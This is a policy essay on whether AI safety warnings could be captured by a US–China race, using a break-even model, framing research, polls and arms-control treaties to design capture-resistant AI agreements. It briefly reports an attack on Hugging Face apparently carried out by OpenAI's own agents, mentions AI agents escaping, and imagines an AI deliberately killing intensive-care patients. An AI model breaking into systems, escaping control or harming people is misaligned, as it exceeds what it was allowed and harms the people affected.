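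The Biden administration apparently needed little persuading either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists on their private conversations with its senior officials. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but basically told the journalists that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first.

Washington is therefore already alarmed about China, though Beijing may be less alarmed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. This is a good reason to avoid warning that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate everyone else, but a weaker reason to avoid warning that nobody can control such a system.

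Even a warning of the second kind might increase support for weapons. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries that January. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw more risk in AI also tended to support military AI more. This is only a correlation, and a generally gloomy view of the world could explain both attitudes.

Competitors can probably find alarm more easily than legitimacy. A chipmaker or contractor that talks about beating China has an obvious interest, whereas a scientist who has warned about AI for years does not. Similarly, Lutnick's case against DeepSeek carried more weight because a government testing centre had evaluated the models. The second premise is therefore more plausible when a competitor needs a respected name or a technical finding than when it only needs a reason for people to be afraid.

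### A break-even rule

The third premise compares a gain in one future with a harm in another, so it requires probabilities. Let q be the chance that a shock leads to talks and B the gain from having prepared if it does. Let r be the chance of capture if talks don't open, and H the added harm from capture. Preparing pays when

qB > (1 − q)rH

With invented numbers, suppose that q = 0.3, B = 10 and r = 0.5. The left side is 3 and the right side is 0.35H, so preparing is worthwhile as long as H is below about 8.6.

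H is easy to overestimate, because it covers only the harm the warning adds. Suppose the race that follows capture does 30 units of harm in total. Preparing is still worthwhile if the warning causes less than about 29% of that harm. Someone who thinks the governments would have raced anyway will put H close to zero and prepare. Someone who thinks the warning led a reluctant government to race will put H close to 30, and would prepare only if the chance of talks were above 60%. These two people could agree on everything else, so most of the dispute about the third premise is a dispute about the second.

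The rule also leaves out several things, and each can move the answer a long way.

Capture can also happen during talks, when a negotiator uses a cooperative proposal to gain an advantage. If this has a 20% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 10, the expected gain from preparing falls from 10 to 8, and the limit on H falls from 8.6 to about 6.9.

Preparing can also change q, the chance of talks. Suppose again that talks are worth 20 more than racing, apart from the other payoffs. If preparing raises q from 0.3 to 0.35, it is worthwhile for any H below about 13.8. If it lowers q to 0.25, it is worthwhile only for H below 4. Nobody can measure a change of five percentage points in q, yet it affects the result here more than a fairly large disagreement about B does.

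Finally, advocates can lose credibility. Chinese experts may stop trusting an American colleague whose last warning became an argument for chip controls, and officials may ignore someone who warned about an incident that came to nothing. If this loss amounts to 1 unit whatever governments do, the limit on H falls to about 5.7. But people who predicted an incident can also lose credibility if they have nothing to say when it happens.

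### Does the first interpretation win?

The main reply to the third premise is that people who stay silent after a shock let others interpret it first. Some AI safety advocates therefore want a playbook for the first 72 hours, and plans for the first week and month. The playbook would set out who drafts the public explanation, who briefs policymakers, who contacts foreign counterparts, what to demand and which bad ideas to rebut in advance.

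The advocates give the hypothetical example of clear evidence that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Governments might then have agreed to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They might equally have expanded their own experiments, and become more secretive about them, after seeing how powerful a virus can be. The advocates think the result would depend largely on whether someone with a credible interpretation, a concrete demand and the right contacts was ready within 72 hours.

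The example illustrates the two possible responses well but fits the deadline poorly, because the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Leicht notes in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that serious discussion of a laboratory leak began only years after the pandemic had done its damage. He expects something similar with AI-assisted cyberattacks, with blackouts and ransom demands coming first and questions about how the hackers became so capable coming much later. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents were probably responsible, so a 72-hour plan would have expired four days before anyone at the company knew what to explain.

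Supporters of the playbook cite two communications researchers, Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar, for the claim that the dominant media frame largely determines within 48 to 72 hours how people interpret an event. Neither man's best-known work supports such a deadline. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. He gives no time limit for this. His main evidence is an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72% of participants chose it, but only 22% chose the identical programme when told that 400 would die. The experiment tested the effect of wording, not of which description came first.

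In Iyengar's experiments on news about crime, poverty and unemployment, reports on general conditions led viewers to blame society or failed government programmes, while reports about particular poor people made viewers more likely to blame the poor (summarised in Springer and Harwood, 2023). Iyengar (1996) concludes that television's reliance on individual events leads viewers to hold private individuals responsible more than governments. By analogy, coverage of one careless laboratory would probably lead people to blame that laboratory instead of the way the whole industry develops AI. Advocates therefore have a reason to explain the general problem, but they can't learn from these experiments how quickly they need to do it.

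Experiments that did vary the timing found opposite effects. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) describe earlier work in which people who received competing messages at different times usually gave more weight to the latest one, because they had half forgotten the others. The practical lesson, according to The Journalist's Resource, is to communicate early, often and late. But when Druckman and colleagues let participants choose what to read in their own experiment on health care policy, early frames had more influence and participants rejected later ones. Officials and journalists who follow AI closely also choose what they read, so a first interpretation may last longer with them than with the public.

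Much of the public may go weeks without forming any interpretation of a shock. In late July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which participants show their reactions continuously while listening to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Most of them had not heard of the attack, though it was a month old by then. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so it is hard to say how much the story contributed.

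Advocates may also be competing with a president. *Cascading activation*, Handley's study of how American news media treated Israel's role in the "war on terrorism", concludes that a president's power to spread a frame always exceeds everyone else's. Entman's book *Projections of Power* similarly describes frames as flowing down from the White House to other Washington elites, then to the media and the public. An advocate who publishes on the first day can therefore lose to a president who speaks on the fourth. This counts against the playbook, but it also weakens the case for holding back, because people with little influence over the frame can't do much harm with it.

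Offering a competing frame may still help a little. Rowling, Sheets and Jones (2013) argue that competing frames make citizens more sceptical of the dominant one and more likely to examine its logic. But there may not be much time. Vultee, in *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects*, found that very different news outlets shared the "war on terrorism" frame after September 2001 and diverged only in later years. Anyone who wanted to change the PATRIOT Act by offering another interpretation had only 45 days before it became law, which is far too little time to start from nothing.

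### Keeping proposals in reserve

Leicht objects more broadly to plans that depend on a shock. Safeguards may prevent the small disasters that would have served as warnings, near misses rarely make national headlines, and job losses may come too gradually for any single month to stand out. When a shock does come, it may not be the kind the planners expected (it could be a deepfake that causes a stock market panic), and it may empower people other than them. After a wave of layoffs, for example, politicians would call unions and employers. Leicht also thinks the first shock will matter most, because afterwards the sides will have formed and laws will be in place. He compares such plans to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its border against a German threat, which German forces went around in 1940.

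Leicht gives reasons to lower q and B in the break-even rule. These are reasons not to invest heavily in a demand that only a shock could make realistic, but they aren't reasons to think that preparing does harm. He recommends learning to trace harms to AI quickly and forming alliances with groups whose issues could suddenly become central. Both would be useful even without a shock. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports him, since it led to Senate hearings and a lawsuit even though most people in the dial tests hadn't heard of it.

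Advocates who post on online forums disagree about how much to hold back until a policy window opens. Some would keep policy proposals and communication plans in reserve, and avoid saying things that would reduce their influence now but might sound reasonable after a shock. Others reply that people recognise a disaster as a warning only if someone has already explained the danger to them. They imagine an AI system that deliberately kills intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, the public has lost interest. Both groups want the slow work of persuasion to continue before any shock, so they disagree less than it seems.

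Keeping a proposal private also gives some protection against capture, because a competitor can't use a text it hasn't seen. Suppose that privacy reduces r from 0.5 to 0.05, the remaining chance of a damaging leak, but also reduces B from 10 to 4, because nobody outside has checked or endorsed the proposal. With q still at 0.3, preparing privately is worthwhile if H is below about 34, though publishing is better if H is below about 5.7. Privacy is less effective for a warning, since anyone else who has noticed the same danger can announce it.

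### Experiments on race and shared-danger messages

The risk of adding to a race would be easier to judge if researchers knew how people respond to different messages about AI. The closest experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, was part of a survey reported in January 2019. It randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short articles or none. One urged the US to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an AI arms race would increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The sample was 2,000, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, or about 500 per group if the groups were equal.

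Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The nationalist article did little, but this is only mildly reassuring because every participant, including those who saw no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The nationalist article may have had little to add to that. The Hawking article contained the same warning as Musk's but didn't have the same effect, so chance may explain some of the difference. Three articles and two policy statements gave six comparisons, and if no article had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% significance test.

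Many participants also saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), so a message can increase support for cooperation without reducing support for military investment.

Other experiments are smaller or test something else. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online group estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation on AI. About half of them first imagined being a president whose advisers wanted to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. This group's estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the others', although 38% of the group had authorised the strike. The experiment measured what people expected rather than what they wanted. A later one with 40 Americans, using a similar scenario, found no significant change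 in support for cooperation. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues used a nationally representative sample, but they compared presenting AI as social progress with presenting it as Pandora's box. Participants who saw the social progress version supported AI more, which doesn't show whether fear of AI makes people want to race or to negotiate.

Recent polls suggest that Americans want both stricter AI rules and a lead over China. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority chose stricter rules even if this might cede the lead to China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But in an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's development. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle 2026) found that people who considered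 American dominance very important still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, concluded from an older survey that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can soften support for restrictions. None of these polls randomly assigned respondents to a message about the race with China or one about shared danger.

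Opinion in China also matters and may differ. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI, while Americans had no clear preference. A better experiment would run in both countries and include a group that read nothing about a race. Its results would still apply only to the public, while a handful of officials usually decide on chip controls and crisis channels. For now, nobody can say with much confidence whether a warning about shared danger adds to the pressure to race.

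### Facts, frames and demands

The argument for holding back treats preparation as one thing, but advocates can prepare facts, a frame or a demand. Entman includes remedies in a frame, but here a frame covers only the problem, its cause and who is to blame, because governments can accept someone's account of a danger and reject the proposed remedy. The Hugging Face attack provides an example of each:

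| Preparation | Example | How a competitor could use it | Likely added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | A checked account of what the agents did and how investigators traced them | To show how powerful AI agents have become | Small, unless the details help someone build or attack a system |
| Frame | Any country's AI agents could escape in this way | To keep the claim about power and drop the one about shared danger | Uncertain, because hardly anyone has tested it |
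| Demand | Both countries must report such escapes to each other | To demand reports from the rival while offering few in return | Depends on what each part would do alone |

Facts are nearly always worth preparing. A competitor is likely to use them, because anyone can cite a published account, but most of them would come out anyway, so preparing them adds little harm. If facts are worth only 3 in talks, with r at 0.9 and H at 0.5, preparing them is worthwhile whenever the chance of talks is above about 13%. Facts also help officials who have to decide whether a rival caused an incident. The main kind of fact not worth preparing is technical detail, such as the exact method an agent used to get past its safeguards.

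A frame is harder to hold in reserve, because it works best if people have heard it before the shock. The evidence on frames is also the weakest. Advocates can at least avoid frames that contain the argument for racing, such as the claim that AI will decide which country rules the world.

Demands vary the most, and safety advocates sometimes include ones that serve a competing agenda. The dial tests by Engagious supported a message in favour of safety rules that listed six policies, including requirements that AI companies report worrying incidents and be able to switch their systems off in a crisis, but also stronger export controls on AI chips. Some conservative men in the groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the US regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The list didn't include one, so the script mainly addressed their worry about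 China with export controls, a measure for competing in the AI race.

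## Designing proposals that do little harm if captured

Advocates can choose the wording of their demands but not who takes them up. A government that mainly wants to beat its rival might take the clauses it likes from a draft agreement and ignore the rest. If the draft is well written, this will leave the world little worse off than if it had never been written. In the break-even rule, this means keeping H, the added harm from capture, close to zero.

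The ways in which governments have turned past proposals against their rivals suggest six tests:

1. Each clause would do little harm if a government adopted it alone.
2. The burdens fall on both sides.
3. One side's duties begin only when the other side's do.
4. Monitoring reveals no more than the rule needs.
5. Each side may use what it learns only to check the agreement, and the right to monitor expires.
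6. The public case for the proposal doesn't advertise a decisive advantage.

Baruch's plan for atomic energy failed at least the third, because it would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources long before the US gave up its bombs. Three later agreements did better.

### Equal rights and simultaneous duties

The *Treaty on Open Skies*, signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory. Each member has to accept a set number of flights a year (42 for the US, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for France and 2 for Portugal), and may not make more flights than it has to accept. The first allocation was unequal between some pairs of countries. The US received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which received four over the US. But the totals were nearly equal, since Russia and Belarus could make 26 flights and other members could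 make 28 over them. A government that wanted to keep its own flights and refuse everyone else's would have had to break the treaty openly.

Open Skies also made the large countries start together. It could come into force only after 20 countries had ratified it, including every country with a quota of eight or more, so none of them had to admit foreign aircraft while another was still deciding. In the meantime, the signatories applied a few provisions early, such as setting up a joint commission and exchanging flight clearance numbers. These provisions didn't allow any photography, so a country that signed and then changed its mind would have gained almost nothing. Negotiators of AI agreements could likewise start with the clauses that are safe on their own.

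The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) allowed the US and the Soviet Union 20 short-notice inspections each per year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for five more. Equal treatment was harder to arrange at the factories, because the US wanted inspectors permanently at the gates of Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and no American factory did the same kind of assembly. The negotiators therefore let the Soviet Union station inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had formerly made parts of the Pershing II missile. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. They probably learned less than the Americans did at Votkinsk, but each government could tell its critics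 that it had obtained the same right as the other.

### Checking without seeing everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. Inspectors must be able to find a nerve gas plant without copying a drug company's secrets. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore provides for "managed access", which lets the host put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking for listed chemicals. The host may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Because a host could otherwise call anything secret and end the inspection, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way, for example by lifting part of a cover.

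Managed access would need changes for AI. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. The inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, which would catch a lorry full of chemicals, but an operator could delete the records of a training run in an afternoon. By 2021 no member had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure works between suspicious rivals.

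A country can use cryptography to commit to its records in advance without revealing them. Suppose it has a list of two million AI chips and their addresses. It adds a secret random number to each entry, so that nobody can find the address by guessing, and turns the result into a hash. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one short string is left. It gives this string, the seal, to its rival. If the rival later asks for entry number 1,204,556, the country reveals that entry and about 21 of the intermediate hashes. The rival can recalculate the seal from these without learning anything about the other entries. If anyone has changed the entry since the seal was handed over, the result won't match.

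A neutral site does a similar job with walls and guards. Engineers from both countries could bring their records to a building in a third country, along with a program that both sides have read. They would run the program on a computer chosen at random from a shop's stock, take out only the answer to whether any training run exceeded the limit, and then destroy the computer. Neither method can show that the records were complete. A sealed list is useful partly because any chip found later should be on it, and a country that can't produce the matching entry has broken the rule.

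### Limits on use and on claims

The Open Skies treaty restricts both the equipment and what members do with the pictures. The cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart, and every member must be able to buy the same equipment. The cameras have covers that crews can remove only from outside the aircraft, so they cannot photograph anything on the way to the start of the observation flight. Both sides watch as the film goes into sealed containers, and any member can ask for copies. Members also promise to use the images only for the treaty's purposes.

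Covers on the cameras are a more reliable safeguard than a promise about how the images will be used. In May 2020 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, said that Russia appeared to be using images from Open Skies Treaty flights to help it target infrastructure in the US and Europe, and the US left the treaty that November. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellites take sharper pictures, with a resolution of 25 centimetres. Even if the accusation was true, the flights probably added little to what Russia could buy.

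INF inspectors faced similar restrictions. The host examined their equipment on arrival to make sure it had no other function, and kept it in a store that neither side could open alone. Similar checks might have found the hidden antennas in the UN equipment in Iraq, although a good intelligence service can probably fool an examiner. In ordinary inspections, the host's escorts took the photographs and each side received a copy. The US government's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* describes the short-notice inspections as a way to verify Soviet compliance while protecting both sensitive intelligence sites and forces the treaty didn't cover.

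The INF inspection rights ended in 2001, after 13 years, although the ban on missiles was permanent. The US later accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019 and it lapsed six months later. Inspections might not have settled the dispute, since they had covered only listed sites, but by then the US had no right to inspect even those sites. Monitoring rights would be safer if they expired at the same time as the limit they check. Neither side could then drop the limit and keep monitoring, or be left with a limit it couldn't check.

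The preamble of the INF Treaty refers to the devastating consequences of nuclear war for all mankind, but not to what the missiles could achieve. Proposals on AI are often less careful. In defending their draft treaty against the charge that it would encourage authoritarian rule, Scher and colleagues argue that someone who built an aligned superintelligence might gain "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". An official could quote this argument for stopping as a reason to get there first. Advocates who believe this shouldn't hide it, but they can leave it out of the text they want governments to sign. Whenever they make the claim elsewhere, they can add that, in their view, nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

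### Promises that depend on what others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if others do it too. Treaties with simultaneous duties work this way, and the condition makes it easier for each side to commit. But adding a condition to an unconditional promise weakens it.

The AI developer Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The version that took effect in July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has promised to follow those recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one careful developer paused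 while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This is a serious argument, and governments make much the same one when they refuse to disarm alone. But the condition is looser than those in arms treaties. The INF Treaty came into force when the two governments publicly exchanged ratification documents, whereas Anthropic itself judges whether it is confident about its competitors. Other companies may also copy the change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI was at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but became more positive because of the policy's risk reports. GovAI still worries that other companies will use the policy as an excuse.

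The policy also has a condition that works in the opposite direction. Anthropic promises to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, so a careful competitor can make Anthropic more careful. A good conditional commitment would combine this with a minimum that doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and would name a visible event that triggers the conditional part.

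### A package of four clauses

Suppose American sponsors draft a deal with China that contains four clauses. The package is invented, but each part resembles something that people have proposed:

- **Chip registry.** Within 90 days of its own signature, each country gives the other the serial number, owner and street address of every advanced AI chip on its territory.
- **Location checks.** American-designed chips in China must answer timed messages from servers that the chips' makers run.
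- **Incident channel.** Once both governments have named an office, each must warn the other within 24 hours if an AI system from its country breaks into computers in the other's, and each may ask about unexplained attacks.
- **Training limit.** From the day both countries ratify, neither may train a model with more than a fixed number of operations.

| Test | Registry | Location checks | Incident channel | Training limit |
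|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe alone | No, it is a list of targets | No, they help to enforce export controls | Yes | No, the less honest country could cheat |
| Burdens on both | Yes | No, only on China | Yes | Yes, though it may preserve the leader's advantage |
| Start together | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reveals only what is needed | No | Mostly | Yes, if notices leave out the method of attack | Yes |
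| Limited use and expiry | No | No | No, either side could publish a notice to embarrass the other | No monitoring of its own, and no review date |

The sponsors also announce that the deal will keep America ahead for a decade, so the whole package fails the test for how a proposal is argued in public.

Removing one clause at a time shows who would want to remove it:

| Clause removed | What remains | Who gains |
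|---|---|---|
| Registry | A limit, but no list of the chips it covers | The country with more hidden chips |
| Location checks | A list that inspectors can check only by visiting | The country more willing to falsify its list |
| Incident channel | Monitoring, but no agreed way to explain a chip that stops answering | Neither, since both face more false alarms |
| Training limit | A map of both countries' chips, and tracking of the chips in China | Mainly the US, which could enforce its export controls and train as it liked |

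Removing the training limit is the most dangerous change. It is also the most likely, because the limit is the only clause that would stop either government from doing something it badly wants to do. China would also benefit, because its hackers would have the address of every American data centre.

These checks cover each of the four clauses alone and each set of three, which is eight of the 14 ways the proposal could be partly adopted. They miss the six pairs. The worst pair is probably the registry and the location checks, which together are close to what American export officials already want.

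### Redrafting the registry

The registry needs redrafting before the location checks do. Both fail the same number of tests, but the US could switch off the location checks later, while nobody can take back the registry's list of addresses.

In the new version, both countries hand over sealed lists of their chips on the same day, along with the total number of chips. The entries leave out each chip's owner, since the training limit doesn't require that information. Once the limit is in force, each country may open 200 entries a year by naming positions on the other's list. The host must show inspectors each chip within 48 hours, under managed access. Neither country may use an opened entry to enforce export controls, and the right to open entries ends if either country leaves the training limit.

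Suppose again that a government drops the training limit. If it does so before opening any entries, it has only a total and a string of characters. If it waits a year, it has 200 addresses, mostly of places that satellites can already see. On a list of two million chips, a site with 40,000 chips has a 98% chance of coming up at least once in 200 random draws, while a site with 400 chips, such as a small military laboratory, has a 4% chance. The inspections therefore concentrate on sites large enough to break the rule.

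The redraft still fails the test of equal burdens, because equal quotas favour the country with more chips. Suppose the US has ten million chips, China has two million, and each lists 10,000 of them at false addresses. If each side checks 200 entries at random, American inspectors have a 63% chance of finding at least one false entry, but Chinese inspectors have only an 18% chance, because the American list is five times as long. Allowing China to check 1,000 entries would raise its chance to 63% as well. The Open Skies quotas likewise require large countries to accept more flights than small ones.

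Smuggled chips are a harder problem. An American official who opened an entry and recognised the serial number of a smuggled chip would find it hard to disregard that knowledge, whatever the clause required. Chinese owners would expect this and leave such chips off the list. The drafters could promise not to penalise anyone over a listed chip, but they would then have to defend an amnesty for smugglers before Congress.

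The other clauses need smaller changes. The location checks could cover both countries' chips, with each government running its own servers. The checks could expire when the training limit does. The governments could agree to keep incident notices confidential for a fixed period. The sponsors could say that the deal lowers the risk of an accident that neither country could contain.

### What the tests cost

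The amnesty is one example of how a proposal loses sponsors when its terms are balanced. Laird supported a limit on missile defences because he expected it to help the US, and many supporters of the Chip Security Act want location checks because of China. Supporters like these would have little reason to vote for a registry that export officials can't use.

The break-even rule shows how much support the drafters could lose and still have a proposal worth writing. In the earlier example, talks have a 30% chance of opening and the draft's benefit if they do is 10, while the chance of capture if they don't is 50%. If the first draft would do 12 units of added harm when captured, its expected benefit is 3 and its expected harm is 0.35 × 12 = 4.2, so it isn't worth writing. A redraft that reduces the added harm to 2 lowers the expected harm to 0.7, and is worth writing as long as its benefit in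 talks is above about 2.3, even if that means losing three-quarters of the original benefit. But the case for accepting such a loss depends on the first draft being dangerous. Someone who thinks the US would soon track Chinese chips anyway will put the original harm much lower, and will see losing sponsors as too large a sacrifice for a small gain in safety.

Requiring both sides to act at the same time can also cause delays. Open Skies came into force only in January 2002, almost ten years after it was signed. If each of two governments is willing to go ahead in 60% of years, independently of the other, both are willing in only 36% of years. Smaller steps reduce the risk of going first. If the two countries take turns opening 20 entries at a time, a government that stops after seeing the other's 20 is only 20 entries ahead.

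The order of the steps matters as well as their size. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. If the process stopped early, governments would have revealed information about their chips without limiting anything. Countries could reduce this risk by exchanging sealed lists at the beginning and opening the entries only after the limit had started.

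Technical change can make a safe clause unsafe. As training needs fewer chips, a military laboratory that inspectors had little reason to visit could become a loophole within a few years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed about sevenfold.

The Open Skies camera limit has aged in the opposite way, since satellites have made the pictures less sensitive and less useful. Treaty members can approve better sensors through their joint commission without amending the treaty, but the commission works by consensus, so any member can block a change. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to repeat the six tests whenever they updated the numbers, and a government that benefited from the old numbers would have a reason to object.

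### What drafting cannot prevent

Some kinds of capture don't depend on a proposal's wording. A government can offer a balanced treaty because it expects a refusal, although the zero option suggests that such an offer is harder to back out of if the rival accepts. A president may have to agree to new weapons programmes to win votes for the treaty, as Kennedy did. A later government can give a safety institute a competitive mission. And officials can secretly break a promise about how they will use what they learn.

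The hardest kind of capture to prevent is the use of the warning behind a proposal. Anyone who proposes a limit on large training runs has to explain why such runs are dangerous, and a government can adopt none of the proposal and still treat the explanation as a reason to race. It may even hurry to finish a large run before the limit begins.

H therefore has two parts, the harm the text could do and the harm the warning could do, and the six tests mostly reduce the first. Suppose the redrafted package does 2 units of harm through its clauses and 3 through the warning. With a total harm of 5, it is worth preparing only if its benefit in talks is above about 5.8. This means redrafting can now remove only about two-fifths of the package's original value, instead of three-quarters, before the package stops being worth preparing. If the same warning is already widely known, however, the draft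 adds little to it, and most of those 3 units disappear.
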